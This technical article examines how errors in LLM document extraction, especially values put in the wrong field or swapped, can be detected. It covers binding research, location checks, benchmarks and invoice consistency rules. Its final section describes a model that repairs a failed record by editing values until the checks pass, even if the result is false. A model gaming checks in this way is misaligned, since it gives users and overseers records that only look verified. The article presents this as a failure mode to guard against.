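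The explanations of individual errors should also be treated with caution, because a language model proposed them. In one case, the extractor read the capital I at the end of a product code as a 1, but the stated cause is a confusion between the quantity and the item number.

In another example, from a delivery table, the extractor returned item number 8 where the gold annotation has 1, and quantity 7 where it has 13. The stated cause is that text recognition ran the two columns together, but this may instead be a pairing error in the scoring, like the one that can arise when two line items swap prices. In the table, item 1 has a quantity of 7 and item 8 has a quantity of 13. If the scoring program had compared each of these rows with the other, it would have reported exactly these mismatches, even if the extractor had read both rows correctly.

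### How language models link entities to attributes

Even with a clear schema and an intact page, a model must track which price belongs to which item, a task researchers call binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied binding in two families of open models, Pythia and LLaMA. They gave the models short passages that place, say, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asked where one of them lives.

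A language model converts each word it reads into activations, which are long lists of numbers. Feng and Steinhardt found that the activations of a bound pair contain a shared label, which they call a binding ID. In simplified form:

activation of an entity = f(entity) + b(k)

activation of its attribute = g(attribute) + c(k)

Here f and g represent the content of the words, and the vectors b(k) and c(k) mark them as members of pair k. On the invoice, line item 1 and 150.00 would both carry the mark for k = 1, and line item 2 and 200.00 the mark for k = 2. To find the price of line item 2, the model looks for a price with a matching mark.

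Feng and Steinhardt found evidence for this by editing the models' activations. They estimated the difference between two marks by averaging over many passages, then added it to the activations to swap Alice's and Bob's marks. The models then gave each person the other's city, so the edit deliberately produced a wrong-record error without changing the text. Feng and Steinhardt also found that the marks lie in a continuous space, and that models have trouble telling apart marks that are close together.

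In later work, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) connected the marks to order. Their paper, *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, used passages that list the contents of several boxes. They found a small part of the activation that mainly encodes the order in which the pairs of box and contents appear. By shifting the activation along that direction, they could make a model name the contents of a different box.

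Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models on ten binding tasks and found that retrieval by order, which they call the positional mechanism, works well for short lists but becomes unreliable in the middle of long ones. They built pairs of inputs for which different retrieval mechanisms would give different answers, copied activations from one input to the other, and recorded which answer the model gave. In longer lists, the models compensated with two other mechanisms. In the lexical mechanism, the model uses the content of the other member of the bound pair. For example, when asked who loves pie, it looks for the name bound to "pie". In the reflexive mechanism, it follows a direct pointer to the answer. A mathematical model that combines all three mechanisms agreed with the language models' predictions about 95% of the time.

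For an invoice with thirty line items, these findings lead to several predictions:

- Wrong-record errors should become more common as the number of rows grows, and should be most common in the middle rows.
- The wrong value should tend to come from a neighbouring row, because a slightly wrong position points to the row above or below.
- Distinctive item names or codes should help, because they give the lexical mechanism something to match. Rows that repeat the same product name should be harder.

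The many wrong-record errors that Kosuri and colleagues found in clinical-trial papers are consistent with this reasoning. So is the error with the neighbouring skill card, though it could also have a simpler explanation, that the model read slightly to one side of the right place. None of the three binding studies tested document extraction, and they mostly used short artificial texts with one-word answers. A developer could fairly easily check whether the middle rows of a real invoice have the most errors.

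Binding, which concerns which item a price belongs to, explains only some of the errors. It has little to do with whether a model can distinguish a net amount from a gross one.

### Who did what to whom

Role reversal in running text has a further possible cause, which is that language models may represent the roles in a sentence only weakly. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested this with 94 simple sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". They wrote several variants of each, two of which matter most:

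| Variant | Who saved whom | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| The author was saved by the lawyer | same as the original | different |
| The author saved the lawyer | reversed | same as the original |

Either person could plausibly save the other, so only the grammar shows who saved whom. Denning and colleagues ran the sentences through four models: BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. They took the activations that represent each whole sentence and measured how similar each variant's were to the original's.

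In all four models, the sentence with the roles reversed was closer to the original than the passive sentence with the same meaning. This held for nearly every set of sentences in BERT and for most sets in Llama 2. But about 120 people who rated the similarity of the same kinds of pairs judged the passive sentence to be closer.

The roles could still be encoded in a small part of each model, where an overall comparison would miss them. To check, Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 sentences about one person giving something to another, using 12 grammatical structures. They trained a simple classifier to decide from the activations whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver. They used 10 of the structures for training and tested it on the other two, so it couldn't rely on a shortcut such as looking for the word "by". They found little evidence of role information in any subset of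 the models' hidden units, the numbers that make up the activations.

They did find it in the attention heads, the components that determine how much each word draws on the others. Some heads captured the roles reliably, whatever the grammatical structure. They could run this test only on BERT, because it requires attention to later words as well as earlier ones, and the other three models attend only to earlier words. So at least one model extracts the roles, but they influence its representation of the sentence much less than they influence human judgments.

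If a model treats a sentence and its reversal as almost the same, it has only a fairly weak signal for telling the buyer from the seller, which helps explain role reversal. Models that judge whether one sentence follows from another have shown a related weakness, accepting a sentence because it uses the same words as the other.

However, the study is poor evidence about current extractors. Its largest model has 8 billion parameters, and Denning and colleagues excluded models tuned on human feedback because they wanted to know what models can learn from word prediction alone. They also didn't ask the models any questions. A model can have very similar activations for two sentences and still correctly give different answers to "Who saved the author?", because a small difference may be enough. A linear classifier can also miss information that a model encodes in a more complicated way.

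The test sentences are also harder than most business documents in one respect, because grammar is the only clue they contain. An invoice, for example, usually prints "Bill to" above the buyer's name. A contract is more like the test sentences, because it may describe the same two companies in both active and passive sentences, and either company could plausibly be the one that pays.

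## Checking where on the page a value came from

A value's position on the page often shows which field it belongs in. On the Northgate invoice, 3 March 2026 follows the label "Invoice date" and 2 April 2026 follows "Due date". A substring check ignores the labels, but a verifier, meaning any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores an extracted value, can use them. The procedure goes like this:

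1. The extractor returns each value with an evidence span, the stretch of text or region of the page from which the value supposedly comes.
2. The verifier confirms that the value is in the span.
3. The verifier tests whether the span's surroundings fit the field. On a form, the surroundings are the nearest label. In a table they are the row and column headers, in a contract the section, and in a transcript the speaker.

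Without the test of the surroundings, the check is still role-blind. An extractor that swaps the two dates can return an accurate span for each, and each date will be in its span. With the test, a value v passes for a field f only if

s(e, v) = 1 and label(e) is in A(f)

Here s(e, v) = 1 if v occurs in the evidence span e, label(e) is the label next to the span, and A(f) is the set of labels that suit the field f. For the due date, A(f) might contain "Due date", "Payment due" and "Pay by". Suppose the extractor gives 3 March 2026 as the due date. The value occurs in its span, but the label is "Invoice date", so the verifier rejects it. If the verifier reads the labels correctly, only the correct assignment passes out of the 24 that satisfy the schema and the substring check.

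### Labels, columns and rows

The amount 200.00 needs more care because it is both the tax and the unit price of the second line item. Suppose the line items are in a table with the headers "Quantity" and "Unit price", and the tax is on its own line below.

| Extracted as | Evidence span | Surroundings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | tax line | label "Tax" | passes |
| Tax | second line item | header "Unit price" | fails, although the value is right |
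| Unit price, line item 2 | second line item | header "Unit price", same row as quantity 2 | passes |
| Unit price, line item 1 | second line item | header "Unit price", but not in the row with quantity 4 | passes on the column, fails on the row |

In the second case, the extractor gets the tax right by luck. A reviewer may find the rejection annoying, but it exposes a real mistake.

Checking the column header can't catch the last case, a wrong-record error, because both prices are in the same column. The verifier has to check whether all the values in a record come from the same row.

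Both kinds of error occur in the sample outputs in *ExtractBench*. One document is a Texas form about water from oil and gas wells, with a column of numbers at the end of dotted lines. Gemma4 26B, an open model, skipped one number and moved the next four values down a line:

| Field | Correct value | Gemma4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Water from producing properties | 49412 | 49412 |
| Water from other sources | 11510 | not returned |
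| Total water received | 60922 | 11510 |
| Hydrocarbons skimmed | 17 | 60922 |
| Tolerance | 25 | 17 |
| Excess | 0 | 25 |

A verifier that read the label on each number's line should catch all four wrong values. In the other example, a health insurer's payment statement, GPT-5.4 Nano gave the second claim an allowed amount of 716, which is the first claim's amount. The correct amount is 696. Both are allowed amounts, so only checking which row or claim the value came from would catch the error.

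### How LangExtract locates a value

Many extractors return values without locations, so other software has to find where each value came from. In LangExtract, the open-source library that Goel and Kiraly announced, the language model returns a list of extractions, each with a class (such as "person"), the extracted text and optional attributes. Ordinary code, called the aligner, then searches the source for the text and records the character positions where it starts and ends.

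LangExtract's *Alignment and Spans*, a guide to a version of the library for the programming language Elixir, describes the search. It follows the same steps as the original library but counts bytes instead of characters:

1. The aligner goes through the whole list and looks for exact matches that don't overlap and that occur in the same order as the extractions. If the model extracts the same name twice, the first extraction gets the first occurrence and the second gets the next one.
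2. It searches for each remaining extraction separately and takes the first exact match, ignoring capitals.
3. If there is no exact match, it looks for the opening words of the extraction.
4. If that fails too, it accepts an approximate match that covers at least 75% of the extraction's words, as long as those words make up at least a third of the matched passage.

This search does not use the class, so the alignment does not depend on the role given to a value. Suppose the model returns Harbour Foods as the seller and then Northgate Supply as the buyer. The names appear in the opposite order on the page, so the ordered search can place only one of them. The separate search finds the other, and both get the status "exact".

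The aligner can also assign a correct value to the wrong position. If the tax is the only extraction, the aligner matches 200.00 to the second line item, where that number first appears. If the model extracts the subtotal before the tax, the ordering rule leads the aligner to the correct occurrence, because the tax comes after the subtotal on the page.

In the original library, an extraction that the aligner can't find has no position, and LangExtract's instructions suggest filtering such extractions out. This removes many invented values, but some may still get a position. For example, an invented due date of "3 April 2026" starts with the same "3" as "3 March 2026" on the page, so under the rule about opening words, the aligner could attach the whole date to that one character. A developer who wants only verbatim values should therefore keep only exact matches.

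The aligner doesn't locate attributes, which the documentation for the Elixir version of LangExtract calls "untrusted model output". Suppose a developer extracts people from a staff letter and stores each person's salary as an attribute. If the model assigns Bob's salary to Alice, the aligner still finds "Alice" and reports an exact match, so the wrong salary passes. An invented salary would pass too, so alignment is weaker than a substring check for attributes.

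Many attributes have no location in the text. In an example from Goel and Kiraly, Romeo's emotional state is "wonder", which is an interpretation of the text. A salary, however, does occur in the letter, so the developer can extract it as a separate item with its own position and then test whether it is next to the right name.

### Other ways to find the location

The extracting model can also return each value's location. In *LMDX* (2023), an early method of this kind, the model writes coordinates along with each value, and a program confirms that the text is on the line given by the coordinates. The location is reliable only to the line. If an invoice has the seller's and buyer's names side by side on the same line, the check can't show which one is under "Buyer".

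For contracts, the software company Ironclad has the extracting model describe in words where it found each value. *Systems for Grounding AI Extraction in the Source Document*, by Kutiyanawala, Zhou and colleagues, gives an example in which the job title "Chief Executive Officer" occurs twice on a page, in an introductory paragraph and in a signature block. The model returns the job title with a hint that it is in the vendor's signature block, directly below the signature of Jane Smith. A second model uses the hint and the recognised text to pick the right occurrence.

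The model should give a numbered section as its hint if it can, then a heading, then neighbouring words, and only as a last resort a position such as "at the top of the page". Every hint must also include five to ten words of nearby text.

A hint like this is useful to a verifier because it describes the surroundings expected for the field. But if the second model finds no match, Ironclad's system falls back on text matching and always tries to return some location, so a highlighted passage is weak evidence that the value is correct. Kutiyanawala and colleagues report that the share of counterparty details users accepted without editing rose by 12 to 15 percentage points. However, Ironclad had also replaced its extraction model, so the gain isn't due to the location system alone.

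*VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) adds a page location to each extracted value without changing the extractor. Gemini 3 Flash extracts the values. A small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, then receives the page, the field names and the values, and returns a box for each value. A program reads the words inside the box, compares them with the value and counts how many other places on the page contain that value.

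The small model was poor at this until they trained it for the task. The table shows the share of fields for which each method found the right location:

| Documents | Model before training | Model after training | Text search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training documents | 42% | 85% | 57% |
| Share-ownership notices (FormNLU) | 2% | 59% | 69% |
| Foreign-agent filings (VRDU) | 42% | 70% | 67% |

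Text search did best on the share-ownership notices, where the extractor returns values as they appear on the page. It fails when the extractor reformats a value. In one currency column, it found no match for 688 of 1,263 fields.

### Learning where a field usually is

A list of acceptable labels needs upkeep, because one supplier prints "Bill to" and the next prints "Customer". Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, avoid such lists by comparing each page with earlier documents. Their program finds every occurrence of the extracted value, allowing for different date and number formats. For each one it chooses an anchor, which is the nearest label-like word to the left on the same line or, failing that, a word directly above. It then calculates the offset

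z = (centre of the value − centre of the anchor) / height of the anchor

and estimates how likely this offset is for the field, mainly from the 50 earlier documents with the most similar layout.

If the value occurs several times, the program averages the likelihoods. Taking the highest one would make a wrong value look right whenever one of its copies was in a plausible place. But averaging penalises correct values that repeat. On the invoice, the correct tax of 200.00 would get only about half the likelihood it would get from its correct position alone if its other occurrence, in the line items, is an implausible place for a tax.

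The program doesn't read the anchor's words, which makes the two dates harder to tell apart. The nearest word on the left is "date" in both "Invoice date" and "Due date", so the two offsets are almost the same. The method has to rely on other features, such as the value's absolute position on the page, including how far down it is.

Jin and colleagues combine the layout features with legibility measures, validation rules and agreement with a second extractor. The combined score separated correct from incorrect values with an AUROC of 0.915 to 0.997 on three datasets, compared with 0.54 to 0.74 for the extractors' own confidence. In one example, Gemini confused the sender and recipient of an invoice with a confidence of 0.953, while the combined score was 0.145. In another, Gemini gave the time of printing as the issue date, with a confidence of 0.943 and a combined score of 0.083.

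Layout accounted for 49% of the influence on the combined score, so the results don't show how well checking location would work alone. The layout features also add little for a new template, because the program has no similar documents to compare it with. Jin and colleagues consider this a mild limitation for a bank, since most of its documents use recurring templates.

### How accurate the locations are

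A location check needs accurate locations, but extractors often return inaccurate ones. Benchmarks usually compare the returned box with the correct one by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU is 100% for identical boxes and 0% for boxes that don't overlap. In *ExStrucTiny* (2026), a benchmark of extraction from document images, models often returned a correct value with the wrong location. No model had an average IoU above 14.4%, although the best one found the right page 84.3% of the time.

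*ExtractBench*, from July 2026, tests newer systems on 370 business documents (4,869 pages) of 67 types, each with its own schema. The benchmark counts a field as grounded only if the value is correct and the returned box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with an accepted box on the right page. A second, easier score requires only the correct value and the right page.

| System | Value F1 | Word-level grounding F1 | Page-level grounding F1 |
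|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 95.6% | 46.4% | 84.9% |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 90.4% | 43.3% | 71.7% |
| LlamaExtract Agentic | 89.5% | 44.1% | 66.1% |
| LlamaExtract Cost-Effective | 86.8% | 40.4% | 64.2% |
| Extend Max Context | 86.3% | 25.1% | 48.9% |
| Datalab | 64.5% | 2.0% | 48.5% |

The other eight systems, which include general-purpose models and coding agents, scored zero on grounding because they don't return locations by default. One of them, Codex with GPT-5.5, had the second-highest value F1, at 93.6%.

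The value score covers every document, but the grounding scores cover only those with verified boxes. The word-level test is also strict, because the accepted boxes fit tightly around the words. A box of the right height fails if it is more than twice as wide as the accepted one, even if the value is inside it, though it may be good enough for a person who only needs to find the value on the page. The scores therefore don't show that the top system read half of its values from the wrong place.

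The benchmark comes from LlamaIndex, which sells LlamaExtract, the product that scored highest in all three columns. For the scanned forms, one extraction system proposed the boxes and human annotators corrected them. This could favour systems that draw boxes in a similar way.

A live verifier can't use the benchmark's grounding rule, because the rule needs the correct value and an accepted box from the gold annotation. A new invoice has no gold annotation, so the verifier has to judge the location from the page itself. The benchmark's scores are still useful for choosing an extractor.

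### Evidence of the right type

A related problem arises when a language model explains the output of another program. In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) studied a program that chooses credit cards for a household and a language model that explains the choice. For each claim, the model lists the records, names and numbers it relies on. Three rules test whether these appear anywhere in the lists of what the program returned. Like a substring check, they don't test whether a number belongs with the claim.

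Another rule requires each claim to cite the right type of evidence. For example, a claim that a card's annual fee is worth paying must cite a record of the break-even spending, and a claim that one card beats another must cite a record of the best card in the relevant spending category. This is like requiring a due date to come from a place labeled "Due date".

Gupta gave each model one chance to correct its rejected claims. Almost all the claims that still failed broke the evidence-type rule:

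| Model | Rejected claims | Broke the evidence-type rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 672 | 652 | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 763 | 753 | 98.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 841 | 841 | 100% |

In a smaller rerun, Gupta examined 139 claims that had broken this rule. All but one cited evidence of the wrong type. For example, 25 of the 40 rejected claims about fees cited a record of which card was best in a category.

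These claims violated a rule but may still be true. The original prompt didn't specify which type of evidence each claim needed. Only the error messages did, and many claims still failed after the models received them. Three people reviewed 25 of the rejections, and a majority agreed with 22 of them. One reviewer was more lenient and accepted a record of overall totals as support for a comparison between cards, which Gupta considers a defensible reading.

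The reviewers saw only rejected claims, so their answers don't show how many bad claims the rule lets through. It probably lets some through, because it requires one record of the right type but doesn't test whether the claim's numbers come from that record. A claim that assigns one card's fee to another card could satisfy all four rules. An invoice check that tests the column header but not the row has the same gap.

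### Where location checks fail

Repeated values are hard to check even when the verifier has found every occurrence. On the insurer's payment statement, 716.00 appears three times within the first claim, as the allowed amount, the deductible and a reduction. If the extractor returns no location, the verifier can accept the value when any occurrence fits the field, but that doesn't show which one the extractor read. Requiring every occurrence to fit would reject correct values.

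A single printed value can also belong in two fields. If an invoice shows only one total, Jin and colleagues instruct the extractor to use it for both the gross amount and the amount due. A verifier that allows each location to fill only one field would reject one of these correct answers.

Labels can be far from their values. In the invoice's second line item, the nearest text to the left of 200.00 is the quantity 2, while the header "Unit price" is at the top of the table. In a long table, the header may be on an earlier page. Of the 370 documents in *ExtractBench*, 91 have tables that continue across pages, and 42 have tables whose headers aren't above the data. Similarly, a speaker in a transcript may talk for several pages after the only mention of their name.

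A verifier working from text that has lost the page's layout can attach the wrong label to a value, just as the extractor can. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a benchmark for software that converts pages to text, tests for this on forms. It classes a wrong value or a value with the wrong label as a critical error, and a typo as a minor one. Like *ExtractBench*, it needs gold annotations.

Fields that share a type are harder to verify in general. Harikrishnan and colleagues trained a program to estimate whether each extracted value was correct. In all six of their test settings, its AUROC was 0.050 to 0.133 lower on fields that shared a type with another field in the schema. These fields, such as the invoice's two dates, are the most likely to be confused with each other.

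Location evidence can also support a wrong answer. A model that receives "due date: 3 March 2026" and has to draw a box will probably draw it around that date, even if the date has a different label on the page. The verifier then detects the error only if it reads the label independently. It should also check the extractor's description of the location against the page, because the extractor can wrongly write that the date is next to "Due date".

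Even a genuine row label may not be enough to confirm a value. If the extractor takes last year's total instead of this year's and returns an accurate box for it, the row label is still "Total", so the figure passes unless the verifier also checks the year at the top of the column.

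## Checking values against each other and against outside records

A verifier can also compare the extracted values with each other, without checking the page. On an invoice, the subtotal and tax should add up to the total, and the due date shouldn't normally be earlier than the issue date. These rules need no labels or evidence spans, so they still work when the layout is lost or the extractor returns no locations.

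A rule detects a swap only if the swap makes the rule false. Write x for the correct record, σ(x) for the same record with two values exchanged, and R for the rule. R detects the swap if

R(x) is true and R(σ(x)) is false

A check that treats two fields alike can't detect that their values were swapped, because the result is the same either way. Addition and multiplication ignore order, so checking a sum or product won't reveal that two of the numbers being added or multiplied are in each other's fields. Subtraction and "not later than" depend on order, so checks that use them can detect a swap.

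### From 24 assignments to one

The Northgate invoice has 24 assignments that satisfy both the schema and the substring check. Three ordinary accounting rules eliminate 22 of them.

| Rule added | Assignments left | Swaps that still pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | all |
| Invoice date not after due date | 12 | parties, amounts |
| Subtotal + tax = total | 4 | parties, subtotal with tax |
| Tax = 20% of subtotal | 2 | parties |
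| An outside fact about the parties | 1 | none |

The sum rule allows two of the six arrangements of the amounts, because 1,000 + 200 and 200 + 1,000 both equal 1,200. The 20% tax rate fits only the arrangement with 200 as the tax on 1,000, since 20% of 200 is 40.

The rate rule is also the most fragile of the three, because it fails whenever a different rate applies. A weaker rule, that the tax must be smaller than the subtotal, would catch the same error here. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rule for receipts and invoices, requiring the tax rate to lie between 0 and 1. A tax of 1,000 on a subtotal of 200 implies a rate of 5, so it would fail this check.

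If the extractor can use a value twice, the three rules leave 12 of the 432 possible assignments. One reason is that the ordering rule accepts 3 March as both the invoice date and the due date. If the invoice's terms are "payment within 30 days", a program can prevent this by adding 30 days to 3 March and rejecting any due date other than 2 April.

Northeastern University's *Inside the Noise* (2026), an account of invoices in property management, notes that such terms can override the due date printed on the invoice, so a correctly copied date may fail recalculation. *Time as Structure* (2026) describes a similar check for legal documents, in which a language model translates extracted rules into a program that recomputes the dates. Agreement doesn't show that the dates are correct, because the original and recomputed versions may both rely on the same misread date. The check also had little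 to compare, since only 16 of 45 documents had a field for which both versions gave a value of the same kind.

### Finding the buyer

The last two assignments differ only in which company is the buyer. Arithmetic cannot distinguish them because neither name enters into any sum, so the verifier needs a fact from outside the invoice.

The simplest outside information to check against is whose accounts the software is processing. If it handles only Harbour Foods' purchases, Harbour Foods must be the buyer. If it also handles Harbour's sales, knowing that Harbour is one of the parties doesn't show whether the buyer and seller names have been swapped.

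Another option is to check the names against a company's supplier list, which is part of its master data (its standing records of suppliers, customers and products). Northgate should be on Harbour's list and Harbour shouldn't, so swapped names would fail the check. But the list can't show which company was the supplier in a deal between two that regularly sell to each other. Northeastern University also describes problems with outdated lists, frequent additions of new vendors, and vendors that share a name and differ only in details such as a phone number.

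A company register can confirm that a tax number belongs to a particular company. If the extractor swaps the buyer's and seller's names but leaves the seller's tax number in place, the name in the seller field no longer matches the number. If it swaps the tax numbers along with the names, each name still matches its number and the check misses the error. The register doesn't record who sold the goods, so the verifier must still establish from the page that the number is the seller's.

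### Line items

The two line items contain the numbers 4, 150, 2 and 200. If the schema gives quantities and prices the same type, there are 24 ways to put these numbers in the four fields. Only eight of these satisfy the rule that quantity times price, summed over the lines, must equal the subtotal of 1,000.

Four of the eight results list the same two lines in the opposite order, which is usually harmless. Of the other four, one is correct and three have the quantity and price swapped in one or both lines. A swap doesn't change the line's total, since 150 units at 4.00 and 4 units at 150.00 both cost 600.

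Swapping the unit prices between the lines breaks the rule on this invoice, but it wouldn't on every invoice. For two lines with quantities q₁ and q₂ and prices p₁ and p₂, the swap changes the sum by

(q₁ − q₂)(p₂ − p₁)

Here the change is 2 × 50 = 100. If the buyer had ordered the same quantity of both items, the change would be zero. The rule therefore cannot detect swapped prices on an invoice where every line has a quantity of 1.

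Printed line totals add a check on each row. If an invoice has line totals of 600.00 and 400.00 and the extractor swaps them, the column still adds up to 1,000.00, but quantity times price no longer matches the line total in either row. The row and column checks together still miss an error in which the extractor keeps all the numbers in place and swaps the product names. Northeastern University gives a similar example, in which a model swaps the amounts 10 and 20 between two properties and the total remains 30.

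### Kinds of rule

Invoice software usually combines several kinds of rule. Răduță and colleagues list checks on sums, date order and plausible ranges for amounts, and *Automated Invoice Data Extraction* (2025) adds format checks and a search for duplicate invoices. The table shows how the principle applies to the common kinds of rule.

| Kind of rule | Example | Error it detects | Error it misses |
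|---|---|---|---|
| Type or format | due date is a date | company name as due date | two dates swapped |
| Range | adult height is 100 to 250 cm | weight of 70 as height | values that fit both ranges |
| Ordering | invoice date not after due date | two dates swapped | one date used twice |
| Sum | subtotal + tax = total | total swapped with tax | subtotal swapped with tax |
| Checksum | check digits in a bank account number | misread digit | seller's account given as buyer's |
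| Uniqueness | a supplier never reuses an invoice number | customer number as invoice number | the same error on the supplier's first invoice |
| Register or master data | tax number belongs to the named seller | names swapped without their numbers | names and numbers swapped together |

A checksum is a calculation on the digits of a single value. It is good at detecting misreadings, but a correctly read value still passes if it is put in the wrong field, as long as both fields hold the same type of value.

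A person's earlier records can make the range of plausible values much narrower. Growthcleanr, a program for cleaning medical data, compares each height or weight with the same person's other measurements. *A framework for conducting GWAS using repeated measures data* used it to flag errors, including heights recorded as weights. It excluded between 4.2% and 16% of measurements, depending on the patient group, but those figures cover every type of error, and some of the excluded values may have been genuine.

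Rules mostly cover dates and numbers, but errors are not always in those fields. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a language model extracted data from ultrasound reports on endometriosis with 97.3% accuracy on dates and 92.7% on numbers, and rules could detect most of the errors in those fields. Accuracy was only 77.3% for categories and 80.0% for text, where the wrong answers were well formed.

### Measured effects

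Hemmer and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between a substring check and arithmetic rules. They trained Ministral-8B, a small language model, to extract up to 53 fields from receipts. Their verifier first runs the substring check and then tests the sums. On the CORD receipts, every document passed the substring check, although 26% had at least one error. The arithmetic rules rejected 15% of the documents. Their percentages imply the following split for every 100 receipts:

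| | Passes the arithmetic rules | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| All fields correct | 71 | 3 |
| At least one field wrong | 14 | 12 |

The rules caught almost half of the faulty documents that the substring check had passed, and a fifth of their alarms were false. The errors include misreadings and omissions as well as values put in the wrong field. On SROIE, a set with more complicated taxes, three-quarters of the documents that passed both the substring check and the rules still had at least one error.

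One reason is that the verifier skips any rule with a blank field, so an extractor that returns few values has fewer chances to fail. The verifier also calculates missing values from the others where it can, and a total calculated from the line items will always agree with them.

A high pass rate on consistency checks is weak evidence of accuracy. *Invoice Information Extraction* (Yashwant, Paikray and colleagues, 2025) ran two extractors on 102 invoices and checked the extracted values against rules such as net amount plus tax plus rounding equals gross amount.

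| Extractor | Fields correct | Consistency checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtractor | 94% | 93% |
| Docling | 63% | 80% |

Docling got more than a third of the fields wrong but passed four-fifths of the checks. Most fields on an invoice, such as names and addresses, don't appear in any sum.

Long financial tables allow more checks. In *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) extracted the budget of the Indian state of Karnataka, which prints totals at several levels. They had no gold annotation, so they relied on two kinds of check. Sums of individual items matched the printed totals in 1,304 of 1,634 cases (80%), and totals that appear in two tables agreed in 648 of 677 cases (96%). Each failure comes with a page, a row and the year columns that don't add up, so a person knows where to look.

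The tables have separate columns for the original and revised budgets of the same year. If the extractor swapped those two headings throughout a table, every column would still add up, so checking the sums would not detect this error either. Comparing the totals with another table would expose the swap, unless the extractor made the same mistake there.

### A physical law as a rule

*An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* uses a rule from physics. Its pipeline first searches each paper for the extracted numbers, allowing for rounding and changes of unit, and removes any it can't find. It then tests whether the numbers belong together. Under standard light, a solar cell's efficiency in percent is

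efficiency = current density × voltage × fill factor / 100

A solar cell's fill factor is its maximum power output as a percentage of its maximum current times its maximum voltage. If the efficiency calculated using the fill factor differs from the reported efficiency by more than 0.2 percentage points, the pipeline discards the entry.

Calculating efficiency from the other three values guards mainly against wrong-record errors in papers that report several cells. Suppose a cell has a current density of 24, a voltage of 1.10 and a fill factor of 80, which give an efficiency of 21.1%. If the extractor takes a fill factor of 70 from the next cell, the formula gives 18.5% and the entry fails the check. If it instead swaps the current density and the fill factor, the product doesn't change and the formula can't detect the error. The pipeline also rejects any voltage of 1.56 volts or more. This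 limit is meant to exclude other types of device, but it also catches a current density or fill factor entered in the voltage field.

Of 4,279 entries from the language model, 99.6% satisfy the formula, compared with 82.2% of 40,640 entries that people extracted by hand for an older database. The comparison favors the model because the pipeline enforces the rule on its entries before they reach the database. Some manual entries also fail for harmless reasons, such as reporting averages over several cells. The project measured the models' precision before applying these filters, so it is unknown how much the rule improves accuracy.

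### Amazon's data-entry checker

Some plausible errors break no rule. *Automatic Detection of Data Entry Errors* (Lepoint, Mansur and colleagues, 2025) describes Amazon's DocuBot, which looks for such errors by comparing the entered data with the source. Amazon staff type the terms of pricing agreements into a form, and DocuBot turns the entries into yes-or-no questions for a language model, such as whether the agreement runs "from 2025-01-01 to 2025-12-31".

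In a sample agreement, a buyer who spends $100 on apples gets 5 pounds of oranges, but the form says $5 worth of oranges. The number is right, but its unit is dollars, which belongs to the other number in the sentence. Arithmetic can't detect the mistake because the bonus isn't part of any sum, but the model does detect it, answering no to the question and explaining why.

Lepoint and colleagues tested DocuBot with 168 questions about 50 agreements, first with correct data and then with one planted error per question. DocuBot took the majority of three answers from Claude Haiku 3.5, and it raised no false alarms and missed one error. In 77 of the 167 detections, one of the three answers was wrong, so a single answer would have caught only about 84% of the errors on average. When the prompt's examples didn't include worked reasoning, recall fell to 60%.

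The planted errors were shifted dates, altered amounts and changed units, not swaps, so these results don't show how well DocuBot detects misassigned values. The design should help, because a question that names both the start and end dates becomes false when the two are swapped.

### Valid documents that break the rules

Even correctly extracted values sometimes fail these checks. After correcting their receipt annotations by hand, Hemmer and colleagues found that 3.5% of the documents in one set and 4.5% in the other still broke a rule. The most common cause was the program misinterpreting commas and full stops in numbers. Other causes were discounts printed only as a percentage, faded or cropped images, and addition errors by the shop.

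On invoices, late fees and discounts listed outside the line-item table make the sums wrong in the same way. A mix of tax rates breaks the 20% rule. Yashwant and colleagues found that most of Docling's failed checks were on invoices with several taxes.

A credit note, which cancels all or part of an earlier invoice, may show negative amounts. A rule that totals must be positive would then reject it. So would the rule that tax must be smaller than the subtotal, because a tax of −200 is greater than a subtotal of −1,000. Checking absolute values instead solves this.

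Payment can be due before the invoice date, for example when a landlord issues an invoice on the 3rd for rent due on the 1st. If the software rejects every invoice with a due date earlier than its invoice date, it will reject these correct dates and accept them when they are swapped. It is safer for the software to flag such invoices for a person to check.

Self-billing, in which the buyer writes the invoice and sends it to the seller, causes the same trouble with the buyer and seller fields. If Harbour Foods self-bills, the invoice arrives at Northgate with Harbour's letterhead. If Northgate's software treats every incoming invoice as a purchase, it will reject the correct record and accept one that wrongly names Northgate as the buyer.

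A check that compares a sum with its total needs some tolerance for rounding. For example, 2.7 + 7.6 = 10.3 becomes 3 + 8 = 10 when each number is rounded to a whole number (Scholtus, 2011, *Algorithms for Correcting Sign Errors and Rounding Errors in Business Survey Data*). But the check then misses swaps that change the sum by less than the tolerance. Hemmer and colleagues allow a difference of 0.5%, which is 5.00 on Northgate's subtotal but 250.00 on a subtotal of 50,000.00. On the larger invoice, swapping two prices could change the sum by 100.00 without being detected.

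### Repairing a record until it passes

A failed rule shows that at least one value is probably wrong, but not which one. A program or model that has to correct the record may then change values until the rules pass, whether or not the new values are true.

Suppose the extractor swaps the dates on the Northgate invoice, recording 2 April as the invoice date and 3 March as the due date. The correct repair changes both fields. Changing only the due date to 2 April is a smaller edit, and the record then passes both the ordering rule and the substring check, but the invoice date is still wrong. Deleting the due date also lets the record pass if the software skips rules with blank fields.

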